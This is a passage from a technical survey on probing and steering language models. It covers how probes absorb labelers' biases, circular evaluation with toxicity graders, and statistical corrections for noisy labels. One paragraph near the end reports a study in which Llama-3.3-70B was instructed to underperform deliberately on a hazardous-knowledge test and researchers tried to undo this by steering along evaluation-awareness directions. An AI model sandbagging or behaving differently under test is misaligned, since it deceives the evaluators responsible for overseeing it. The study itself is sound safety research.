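Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss doesn't single out truth. If $h$ is any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero loss. Which feature the method finds then depends on which one is most prominent in the activations.

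The team tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model. First they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Unsupervised probes fell to 50% accuracy on the review's sentiment, and many of them identified the random word instead. Then the team introduced a character, Alice, as an expert and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment poorly. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment, so the model's activations did contain that information.

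In a subtler version, Alice answered a few example questions about the topic of a text and always got companies wrong. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts. Two other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. The probe in the film-review test doesn't track sentiment, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that it may not track an opinion either. It may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

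Mallen and colleagues found a related weakness in contrast-consistent search, which recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's prompts. Training without a labeler avoids the labeler's errors, but it also loses the information about which feature the researcher wants. In an extreme example from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and a newer unsupervised method did no better than guessing, as its designers expected.

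*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. On politicians' statements, most methods predicted political leaning well and factual correctness poorly, even when prompted for correctness. The tests also included probes trained on correct labels for an easier task (comparing the sizes of numbers). No method was reliable, and combining several helped only partly.

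### A probe that beats the judge's own verdict

The judge model can also be the model being probed, and a probe on its activations can be more accurate than its stated verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked judge models which of two answers people had preferred. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, they trained a small probe on 3,349 human labels and tested it on 590 other items. The probe's accuracy was 0.753, compared with 0.700 for the judge's verdict and 0.659 for a version of the judge fine-tuned on the same labels. On paired predictions, the probe beat the verdict by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.3).

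The activations therefore contain information that the verdict omits. But the probe was trained on people's labels, not the judge's, so the result doesn't show that a probe can overcome its labeler's errors. The comparison was also unfair to the fine-tuned version, because the team used a standard recipe without adjusting it.

Part of the probe's lead may come from surface features. On RewardBench 2, one of the test sources, accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.893, but in another part of the study, a classifier that saw only the answers' lengths scored 0.96 on that benchmark. Length doesn't explain the whole lead. On another benchmark, where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges had an average accuracy of 0.456, while probes on their activations averaged 0.846. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features,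 the probes still reached 0.686, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels. Probes gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports a similar gap in a much smaller model. Qwen 3 0.6B's answers about which reply people preferred were at chance on three datasets, while a probe trained on 500 human-labelled pairs reached 58% to 75% accuracy.

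### When the model surpasses its labeler

If a model keeps improving, a probe's agreement with a fixed labeler can fall for two opposite reasons. The disagreement contains both remainders from the first formula, the part of the concept that the activations miss and the part of the labeler's errors that the probe doesn't copy. If they are uncorrelated, it is simply their sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_r^2] + \mathbb{E}[e_r^2]$$

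The next table gives invented figures for two saved copies of one network. The labeler's average squared error is 3 in both rows, but the later copy no longer represents most of the crude features that cause this error.

| Saved copy | Concept missed | Labeler error copied | Labeler error not copied | Disagreement with labels | Probe's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
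| Later | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The later copy's probe is much more accurate and now beats the labeler, but judged by agreement with the labeler, the copy would seem to have partly lost the concept. The drop in AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish on material is ambiguous for the same reason.

Burns and colleagues observed this kind of divergence in fine-tuned models. All the students were trained to match the labeler's answers, but larger students agreed with the labeler less than smaller ones did, especially on examples it had got wrong. In some of the most successful runs with the extra confidence term, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labeler's. This supports the prediction from the chess results that agreement on a labeler's errors will fall as a model improves, though the comparison was between models of different sizes instead of saved copies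 of one model.

Errors in test labels can hide most of an improvement. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Successive corrections to the test labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points, because many of their correct answers had been scored as wrong under the old labels. One of those corrections, measured separately, raised older systems' scores by barely one point.

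A fall in probe accuracy can also reflect a real loss. Galatolo and Beloucif studied preferences collected from people in many countries. The average activations for preferred and rejected replies were clearly separated in the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, but much closer together in the version trained as an assistant. Because the labels recorded people's own preferences, the smaller gap is unlikely to be the result of a more capable model correcting the labeler.

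### Better or merely different

The most direct evidence comes from gold labels on the examples where the probe and the labeler disagree. For a yes-or-no concept, exactly one of them is right each time. If the probe is right on $b$ of these examples and the labeler on $d$, out of $n$ test examples in total, then

$$\text{probe accuracy} - \text{labeler accuracy} = \frac{b - d}{n}$$

Suppose the probe and the labeler agree on 900 of 1,000 texts. To compare their accuracy, annotators need to label only the other 100, without knowing which answer came from the probe. If the probe is right on 70 of them, it is four percentage points more accurate than the labeler, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. If it is right on 50, it is no more accurate than the labeler. Labeling only the disagreements doesn't reveal errors that the two share, so it can't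 give the accuracy of either.

If a researcher also checks a sample of the cases where the probe and labeler agree, they can separate the examples the labeler got right from those it got wrong. An improving probe should keep agreeing with the labeler on the first group and disagree more on the second. If agreement falls equally on both, the concept has probably become harder to read.

It also helps to score the probe against labels for another feature it may have learned, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion. If the probe disagrees with the labeler because it learned that feature instead, it will predict the feature better than the concept. This check works only for features that someone has thought to test.

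A probe that is more accurate than its labeler can still get some questions wrong that the labeler gets right. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes trained on correct labels with the answers that two older models gave directly. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of their predictions reached 90.5%. Each was right on some questions that the other got wrong. Much of the probes' overall advantage came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain questions. On two of the three datasets, a probe was rarely confidently right when the model was confidently wrong.

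## Does successful steering show that the label was right?

A probe that is more accurate than its labeler still shows only what a network's activations contain. To learn more, researchers often steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as expected. Yang and colleagues, for example, steered four models partly to confirm that their probes represent toxicity. A successful result is easy to overinterpret because three claims are involved: the activations predict the label, the model uses the information behind that prediction, and this information is the intended concept.

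### Having information and using it

Hex is a board game in which two players take turns filling cells until one builds a chain across the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a network that had learned Hex by AlphaZero's method. They trained probes for nine patterns Hex players recognise. One is the bridge, two pieces that can connect through either of two empty cells, so the opponent can't separate them by filling one. For most of the patterns, they also built positions in which the program wins if it plays the moves the pattern calls for and otherwise loses. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with cells that can no longer affect the result, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests.

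The probes also scored lower on these useless cells, so the two kinds of test roughly agreed. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern causes the program to misplay it. Showing that would require an experiment that changes the activations.

### What a push along a direction establishes

Steering is such an experiment. To make a model less toxic, a researcher takes the activation vector $h$ at some layer, subtracts the probe's direction $v$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, and lets the model continue from the result:

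$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Steering doesn't change the prompt or the weights, so it must have caused any systematic change in the output. A probe's score can't provide this causal evidence.

The change may come from anything that $v$ contains, though. Suppose a biased labeler has produced a direction with $k$ units of "mentions a social group" for every unit of toxicity. Suppose also that a grader's score falls by 1 for each unit of toxicity that steering removes, and by $r$ for each unit of group mentions. For small pushes, the score then falls by about

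$$\alpha\,(1 + k r)$$

The labeler's treatment of group mentions determines $k$, and the grader's determines $r$. If the grader ignores group mentions, $r$ is zero and the score measures only toxicity. Steering still succeeds because toxicity falls, but the model also avoids mentioning social groups, and this goes undetected. If one tool is both labeler and grader, the same treatment determines both $k$ and $r$, and the extra $kr$ counts as success.

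### When one tool both labels and grades

Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and describe it in research that relied on the Perspective API. It works like this:

1. A researcher runs a tool on a collection of texts and keeps its verdicts as labels.
2. The researcher uses the labels to compute a steering direction, or to train a model on the texts that passed.
3. The steered or retrained model writes new texts.
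4. The researcher runs the same tool on the new texts and reports how far its score fell.

None of these steps compares the tool with another source of judgement. The next table uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. As in the earlier toxicity example, the tool flags every toxic text and 40% of the harmless texts that contain an identity term. The model writes 1,000 texts before steering and 1,000 after.

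| Texts | Before | Flagged before | After | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless, identity term | 300 | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless, no identity term | 600 | 0 | 860 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 1,000 | 110 |

By the tool's measure, steering has halved toxicity, from 22% to 11%, but toxicity has actually fallen by a tenth. The measured drop is larger because 100 of the 110 flags that disappeared were on harmless texts.

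Hartmann and colleagues name DExperts as a documented case, but it is less circular than their summary suggests. In *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones. For each possible next word, they added the difference between the two copies' scores to the original model's score:

$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

DExperts applies the arithmetic of steering to word scores instead of activations. According to the DExperts paper, people annotated the training comments, which came from one of Jigsaw's public datasets, and Perspective only graded the output. The labels and the grader therefore both reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but the labels don't reproduce Perspective's individual mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective supplied the training labels, which contradicts the DExperts paper.

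One baseline in the DExperts paper is fully circular because Perspective both selected its training data and graded its output. The baseline is GPT-2 trained further on the 2% of a large collection of web pages that Perspective scored as least toxic. The measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would score 0.5 or more for toxicity. It was 0.520 for the original GPT-2, 0.360 for the circular baseline and 0.128 for DExperts, so choosing training data with the grading tool doesn't guarantee the best score.

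Crowdworkers also compared single continuations, and they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they rated it more toxic. This result isn't comparable with the fall from 0.520 to 0.128, because those figures each cover several continuations. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, 0.520 and 0.128 would correspond to about 3% and 0.5% per continuation, and most pairs would contain nothing that Perspective counts as toxic. The crowdworkers' ratings support the claim that toxicity fell, but they can't confirm the size of the drop.

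The paper's sentiment experiments include a real example of a mixed concept. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on positive and negative film reviews, and graded outputs with a classifier also trained on film reviews. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the model trained on positive reviews did best when used alone, with 43.8% positive continuations, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. But they noticed that models used this way tended to turn every text towards films. People had labelled the reviews, and nothing suggests that the labels were bad. The model learned the subject along with the sentiment because all the reviews were about films, and the classifier measured only the sentiment.

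### What people found when they checked

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model only on web documents that Perspective scored at 0.05 or below for toxicity, which left 22% of the original collection. With harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.44 to 0.17, according to Perspective. That result is circular because Perspective both selected the training data and scored the output. But human ratings of toxicity also fell, and they roughly tracked Perspective's scores across the methods tested.

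Human raters disagreed with Perspective about the continuations it still scored above 0.75. The more strongly the team had detoxified the model, the fewer of these the raters judged toxic, and after the strongest measures most were false alarms. In the strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This is the reverse of the invented example, because real toxicity had fallen faster than false alarms, so Perspective overstated the remaining toxicity. A shared grader can therefore err in either direction, and the team needed human ratings to find out which.

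Detoxification can also suppress harmless language while it reduces toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on GPT-2 Medium. The one closest to steering trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations, then shifts them away from toxicity as the model generates text. Crowdworkers rated the output of every method less toxic than the original model's. But perplexity increased by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The labelled comments used for training differ in style from tweets, which probably explains some of the increase on both sets but not the gap between them. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the association between identity terms and toxicity in those comments.

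### Steering with a toxicity probe

Yang and colleagues subtracted the direction of each model's toxicity probe from its last-layer activations. They gave the models prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity and scored the replies with Detoxify. They also measured log perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column shows the change in log perplexity as a ratio.

| Model | Detoxify score before | Detoxify score after | Perplexity multiplied by |
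|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 1.6 |

The team chose the steering strengths to preserve language quality, but Llama's perplexity still more than doubled, rising from 1.94 to 2.72 on a log scale. Stronger steering lowered Llama's toxicity score further, to 0.267, but raised its perplexity to nearly five times the original.

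Detoxify and the probes were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Yang and colleagues report no human check of Detoxify's scores on the steered text. Steering at the last layer is another reason for caution, because little remains after it except the step that turns activations into word scores. Most of these directions lie close to those of swear words, so subtracting one directly lowers the swear words' scores. The toxicity score can fall this way even if the model never uses a representation of toxicity to choose its words.

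In the same study, Yang and colleagues developed a second method, which slightly raises or lowers the activations of about half of a model's neurons, depending on whether each neuron points along or against a toxicity direction. They tried it with the probe's direction and with one made without labelled comments, by subtracting the average vector of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace", from the average vector of five swear words. With the same settings, the ten-word direction achieved between 70% and 88% of the probe direction's reduction in Detoxify score, depending on the model. Most of the measured success therefore didn't require a concept of toxicity any richer than a short list of swear words.

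Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, report a similarly surprising result. They steered GPT-2 Small with the average activations of Jigsaw's non-toxic comments, after subtracting the average for general text, and scored the output with another classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The direction from non-toxic comments lowered the toxicity score, but a direction from "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5 lowered it more. Anyone using steering success to identify the non-toxic direction would therefore have chosen the loving one. A separate sentiment score distinguished them, because only the loving direction made the text much more positive.

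### Truthfulness and a specially trained judge

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, towards true answers. Their labels came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with lists of true and false answers. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes.

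GPT-judge, a pair of GPT-3 models that TruthfulQA's creators had fine-tuned for this benchmark, graded the new answers. One model classifies answers as true or false, and the other classifies them as informative or not. The second is needed because a model could get a perfect truth score by always replying "I have no comment". The direction and the judge therefore both depend on TruthfulQA's standard of truth. The table also includes a multiple-choice score, which needs no judge because it compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The last column shows how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

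| Direction | True | True and informative | Multiple choice | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Probe's weights | 36.3% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 45.1% | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The random direction barely helped, so the gain isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. A comparison at equal disturbance would have been more convincing, because the random direction disturbed the model far less than the difference of means did. Still, Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, so steering harder along the random one presumably gave no better result. The judged truth score rose by 13.5 percentage points and the multiple-choice score by only 3.1. This gap doesn't prove that the judge exaggerated the gain, because writing an answer and choosing one are different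 tasks.

To validate GPT-judge, the team had people rate LLaMA's steered and unsteered answers without knowing which were which. The judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but the team saw no sign that it favoured either kind of answer. This is the right comparison, because an error that is the same for both kinds cancels out when the improvement is calculated.

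Steering also made some answers less informative. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained for conversation, went from 55.6% to 88.6% true answers, but its combined score for truth and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. That score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so the informative share must have fallen from about 93% to 84%.

Results on other benchmarks are the best evidence that the direction captures more than patterns specific to TruthfulQA. Without further tuning, steering raised LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. These scores didn't depend on GPT-judge. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for the Google and trivia questions, so LLaMA might have recognized them by their style, but it didn't write the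 ones in MMLU.

### Judges of character traits

Steering for character traits depends on judge models at more stages. The usual method, persona vectors, appeared in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it starts from a written description of a trait and computes a difference-of-means direction from responses with and without the trait. A judge model filters the responses before this computation and later scores the steered output. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapts the method to eight traits associated with mental-health crises, and also uses the judge's scores to choose which layer to steer. The chosen layer was the one with the highest trait score from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, provided the same judge rated the text's coherence at least 50 out of 100. A quirk of the judge can therefore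 influence the examples, the layer and the final result.

Researchers compare these judges with people, but often only on easy cases. Like the original persona-vector work, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) asked people to compare two responses, one that the judge scored below 20 for the trait and one that it scored above 70. *Steering at the Source* (2026) paired scores above 80 with scores from 10 to 30. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can distinguish a strong trait from a weak one, but it is a poor test for consistent errors. If a judge scores enthusiasm as sycophancy, and very sycophantic replies also tend to be enthusiastic, people will agree with it on nearly every pair.

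Finer distinctions are harder for a model to label. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also had GPT-4.1 identify which of four motives for evil a text showed. GPT-4.1's average F1 against human labels was 0.82. It agreed perfectly with the human labels on sadism but missed more cases of idealism.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a more demanding check. Its judge only filters the data, keeping responses that score below 30 or at least 70 on a scale between two opposite traits. Four annotators labelled 100 responses, including some from the discarded middle, without seeing the judge's scores or which trait the prompt had asked for. They saw a clear trait in 79% of the responses, and the filter kept 82% of those in which they confirmed the requested trait. Losing nearly a fifth of the good examples mainly reduces the amount of data, unless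 the lost ones have something in common. The annotators were colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers, so they may not be typical readers.

*PERSONA* (2026) addresses circular evaluation by comparing its usual judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with three experts and a judge from another company, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them rated the same 200 responses, 20 for each trait. The average correlation between the usual judge and the experts was 0.91, and the second judge did about as well. This is good evidence that the usual judge ranks responses much as experts do. But a correlation over a wide range of responses can stay high even if the judge consistently overrates steered text. Comparing the judge's errors on steered and unsteered responses, as Li and colleagues did for truthfulness, would test for that bias.

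### When steering adds evidence

Steering still provides evidence that probing can't, even if the labels are poor. A probe's score is a correlation, and only an intervention can show that the model's later computation responds to a direction. If subtracting a direction changes what Llama writes, then Llama's output depends on that direction, whatever the annotators thought "toxic" meant. This evidence has limits, because a large push can produce activations that no ordinary text would cause. The swap test by Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the sentiment value for one phrase with the value for another, so the model only received values that real text had produced.

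To call the direction "toxicity", a researcher needs a grader that doesn't share the labeler's biases. Human ratings are the obvious choice, provided the raters don't know which texts the researcher has steered. The researcher also needs to check for side effects on what the model writes about, as well as on how fluently it writes. In the invented example, a count of identity terms would reveal the problem, whereas average fluency might not change.

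A random direction is a weak control in that example because it would leave the tool's score almost unchanged, so the flawed direction would easily pass the comparison. A better control would test the tool's suspected tendency to flag identity terms. The researcher could build a second direction from harmless texts with and without identity terms, and apply it at the same layer, at a strength that disturbs the model equally. If this direction reduced the harmless texts with identity terms from 300 to 50 without removing a single toxic text, the tool's flags would still fall from 220 to 120. The original direction's apparent success would then be mostly due to the tool's tendency to flag identity terms.

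In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore the accuracy by steering. Their probe for whether a prompt looks like a test had an AUROC of 0.816, but steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The model may not use the information the probe detects when it underperforms, or the steering may have been too weak.

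Nguyen and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, and the best of these recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. Features related to deception, testing or multiple-choice questions mostly ranked at the top, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, which had nothing to do with the task, recovered almost 22%. This weakens the evidence that the related features control the underperformance. The emoticon feature raised raw accuracy from 15.6% to about 25%, and the best feature raised it to about 26%. Each question has four options, so a model that had lost track of its instructions and was guessing would also score 25%.

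## How can a study tell the concept from the labeler's habits?

A probe that has learned only the labeler's habits can still score well on held-out data and steer the model successfully, so neither result shows that a probe has learned the intended concept. Researchers need evidence from outside the labeler, and several checks can supply it.

Suppose a researcher wants a toxicity probe for an open language model. She writes a definition of toxicity into a prompt, has a judge model label 30,500 comments, trains a linear probe on 20,000 of them and keeps 10,500 for testing. She picks the comments so that the judge labels half of them toxic, so guessing would score 50%. The figures for this probe are invented.

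### Gold labels from a random sample

The researcher gives 500 randomly chosen test comments to three annotators, along with the definition the judge received. The annotators don't see the judge's or the probe's verdicts, and their majority vote is the gold label.

| Outcome | Comments |
|---|---|
| Probe and judge agree, both right | 430 |
| Probe and judge agree, both wrong | 40 |
| They disagree, probe right | 10 |
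| They disagree, judge right | 20 |

The judge is right on 450 comments (90%) and the probe on 440 (88%). The probe also repeats 40 of the judge's 50 errors. Without gold labels for individual comments, the judge's accuracy and its 94% agreement with the probe would show only that the probe's accuracy is between 84% and 96%.

A random sample gives little evidence about rare kinds of text. If one comment in a hundred contains a reclaimed slur, a sample of 500 will have about five. Comparing the judge's labels with the annotators' also can't reveal a bad definition, because both use the same one.

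Disagreements between the probe and the judge are worth extra labels, since one of the two must be wrong each time. The two disagree on 500 of the other 10,000 test comments. The researcher has the annotators label 200 of these, chosen at random, and the probe is right on 67. If she pooled all 700 gold labels, the probe would seem 72% accurate. If she used only the disagreements, it would seem about 33% accurate, and she would miss the 40 errors that the probe and the judge share.

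The extra labels become useful once she weights them. The probe is right on 91.5% of the agreements in her random sample and on 33.5% of all the disagreements she has checked. Agreements make up 95% of the large set, so

$$0.95 \times 0.915 + 0.05 \times 0.335 \approx 0.886$$

This works because every comment had some chance of being sent to the annotators. If she had sent them only disagreements, 95% of the comments would have had no chance of being included, and no weighting could have corrected for that.

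The annotators will sometimes disagree. Suppose they are unanimous on 430 comments, where the probe is 93% accurate, and split on 70, where it matches the majority only 57% of the time. Dropping the split comments would raise the reported accuracy from 88% to 93% without improving the probe. Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement about toxicity is information about a contested concept, and want researchers to document how it varies with the annotators' identity and the group a comment targets. The researcher could therefore report accuracy against each annotator, or against each group of annotators if the groups differ consistently.

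Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and some comes from comments that are hard for anyone to label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's errors with people's errors on the same task to estimate how much of the model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses a related problem, errors in the gold labels.

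### Correcting the reported score

The probe agrees with the judge on 95% of the 10,000 comments outside the gold sample. Inside the sample, it agrees with the judge on 94% and is right on 88%, so agreement overstates accuracy by six points there. Applying the same correction to the large set gives

$$0.95 + (0.88 - 0.94) = 0.89$$

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as an older method from survey statistics called the difference estimator. Let $f$ be 1 if the probe agrees with the judge on a comment and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the probe matches the gold label. With $N$ comments in the large set and $n$ in the gold sample, the estimate and its 95% interval are

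$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i), \qquad \hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. For a yes-or-no concept, $y$ and $f$ differ exactly when the judge is wrong, so $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is close to the judge's error rate. In the example it is 0.096, and the interval is 89% plus or minus 2.8 points.

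The 500 gold labels alone would give 88%, also plus or minus 2.8 points. The other 10,000 verdicts add almost no precision because the judge is barely more accurate than the probe it is grading. If the judge were wrong on 2% of comments instead of 10%, the interval would be half as wide.

If the labeler is poor enough, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the labeler's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. Here the factor is a little under 0.6, and the result is 88.6% plus or minus 2.6 points. The weighted average of agreements and disagreements gives the same estimate, because both methods make nearly the same adjustment when $f$ is either 0 or 1.

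Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three assumptions behind the method:

- The gold sample and the large set come from the same population. In the example, gold labels for ordinary comments wouldn't do, because half of the test comments are ones that the judge called toxic.
- Nobody used the gold sample to build the predictor. If the researcher reworded the judge's prompt or adjusted the probe after looking at the 500 labels, the errors in the sample would be unusually small and the interval too narrow.
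- The predictor has the inputs it needs for every example. A judge that refuses to rate the most abusive comments would cause a similar problem, because those comments would have no verdict.

Song and colleagues warn that the first two can't be verified from data, so the study's design has to guarantee them. They also describe how to avoid relying on the second, by splitting the gold sample into parts and correcting each part with a predictor trained on the others.

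Design-based supervised learning allows gold samples that aren't uniform. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who use machine labels in regressions. The researcher chooses each text's probability $\pi_i$ of getting a gold label. She then replaces the outcome for every text with

$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - g_i)$$

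where $g_i$ is a prediction of $y_i$, trained on gold labels from other texts, and $R_i$ is 1 if text $i$ got a gold label and 0 if it didn't. The average of $\tilde y_i$ estimates the probe's accuracy. In the toxicity study, each agreement in the gold sample stands for about 21 comments and each disagreement for about 2.3, because the researcher gave disagreements a much better chance of selection. She could give comments with identity terms a better chance in the same way.

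The estimate stays valid however bad the predictions are, as long as she knows every $\pi_i$ and none is zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for both methods: ppi_py in Python and dsl in R.

Both corrections fix an average. They don't improve the probe, and they don't show which of its verdicts are wrong.

### How often uncorrected labels mislead

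In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90% accurate, but a nominal 95% interval computed from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real toxicity dataset, labels from Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, were 57% accurate, and the share of toxic texts estimated from them was off by 35 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 gold labels removed the bias. The typical error was then 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 using the gold labels alone, so these machine labels improved the estimate very little.

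*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured the problem on a larger scale. The researchers had 18 language models redo 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. A conclusion counted as wrong if it conflicted with the one from the original human labels. The best models, including GPT-4o, led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62% of the time.

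Several tasks with accurate labels (F1 scores above 0.93) still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Results near the usual significance threshold were the least reliable. Agreement among human annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, so a task that people find clear isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the team mixed human and machine labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also controlled false positives, but their wide intervals made them miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. None of the hypotheses were about probes, but the same errors could affect a claim that toxicity is easier to read in layer 15 than in layer 10 if the claim rests on a small difference in agreement.

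### A second labeler

The researcher next gives the same prompt to a judge from another company, relabels every comment, and trains a second probe on the same activations. Only the judge has changed, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the judge.

| Probe | Agreement with first judge | Agreement with second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on first judge's labels | 95% | 91% |
| Trained on second judge's labels | 90% | 95% |

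Each probe agrees with its own judge four or five points more than the other probe does. Much of that gap probably comes from habits each probe learned from its judge.

To compare the directions, she can correlate the two probes' scores on the test comments. She shouldn't rely on the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found for truth probes can be low even when two probes score texts alike. She also needs a baseline from two probes trained on different halves of one judge's labels, which will differ a little by chance. If those correlate at 0.97 and the probes from different judges at 0.88, the choice of judge affects the probe.

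*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports widespread disagreement even among frontier models, and concludes that choosing one as an annotator isn't a neutral decision. Regression estimates stay unbiased only if a labeler's errors average to zero for every combination of the explanatory variables, and two models will generally fail this condition in different ways. Swapping one model for another can therefore reveal that a result depends on the labeler, but gold labels are still needed to decide which labeler is right.

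If both judges call reclaimed slurs toxic, swapping one for the other won't expose the error. This is a real risk because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. A different kind of labeler, such as a classifier trained on human labels, is less likely to share the error, but it usually uses a different definition of toxicity. Detoxify, for example, counts profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. If a probe trained on Detoxify's labels disagrees with the first probe about friendly swearing, both may be correct under their own definitions.

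### The largest residuals

The comments on which the probe and the judge differ most may share a feature, as the chess positions with a capturable queen did. To find it, a researcher can rank the test comments by the gap between the probe's probability and the judge's label, then read the top 100. For example, 38 of those might quote abuse to condemn it and have been labeled toxic by the judge, while only 2% of all test comments contain such quotes.

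That is only a lead, because a reader can find patterns in any hundred texts. She should write a rule that finds quoted abuse, apply it to the whole test set, and have annotators label a fresh sample of the comments it finds. If the judge is wrong on most of those, she has found a habit of the judge that the probe didn't fully copy.

Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts that scored highest and lowest on their probe for whether a prompt looks like a test. Some real user requests scored as tests because they were mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems. The labels correctly recorded where each prompt came from, but the probe responded to what the prompt looked like, which is arguably closer to the concept.

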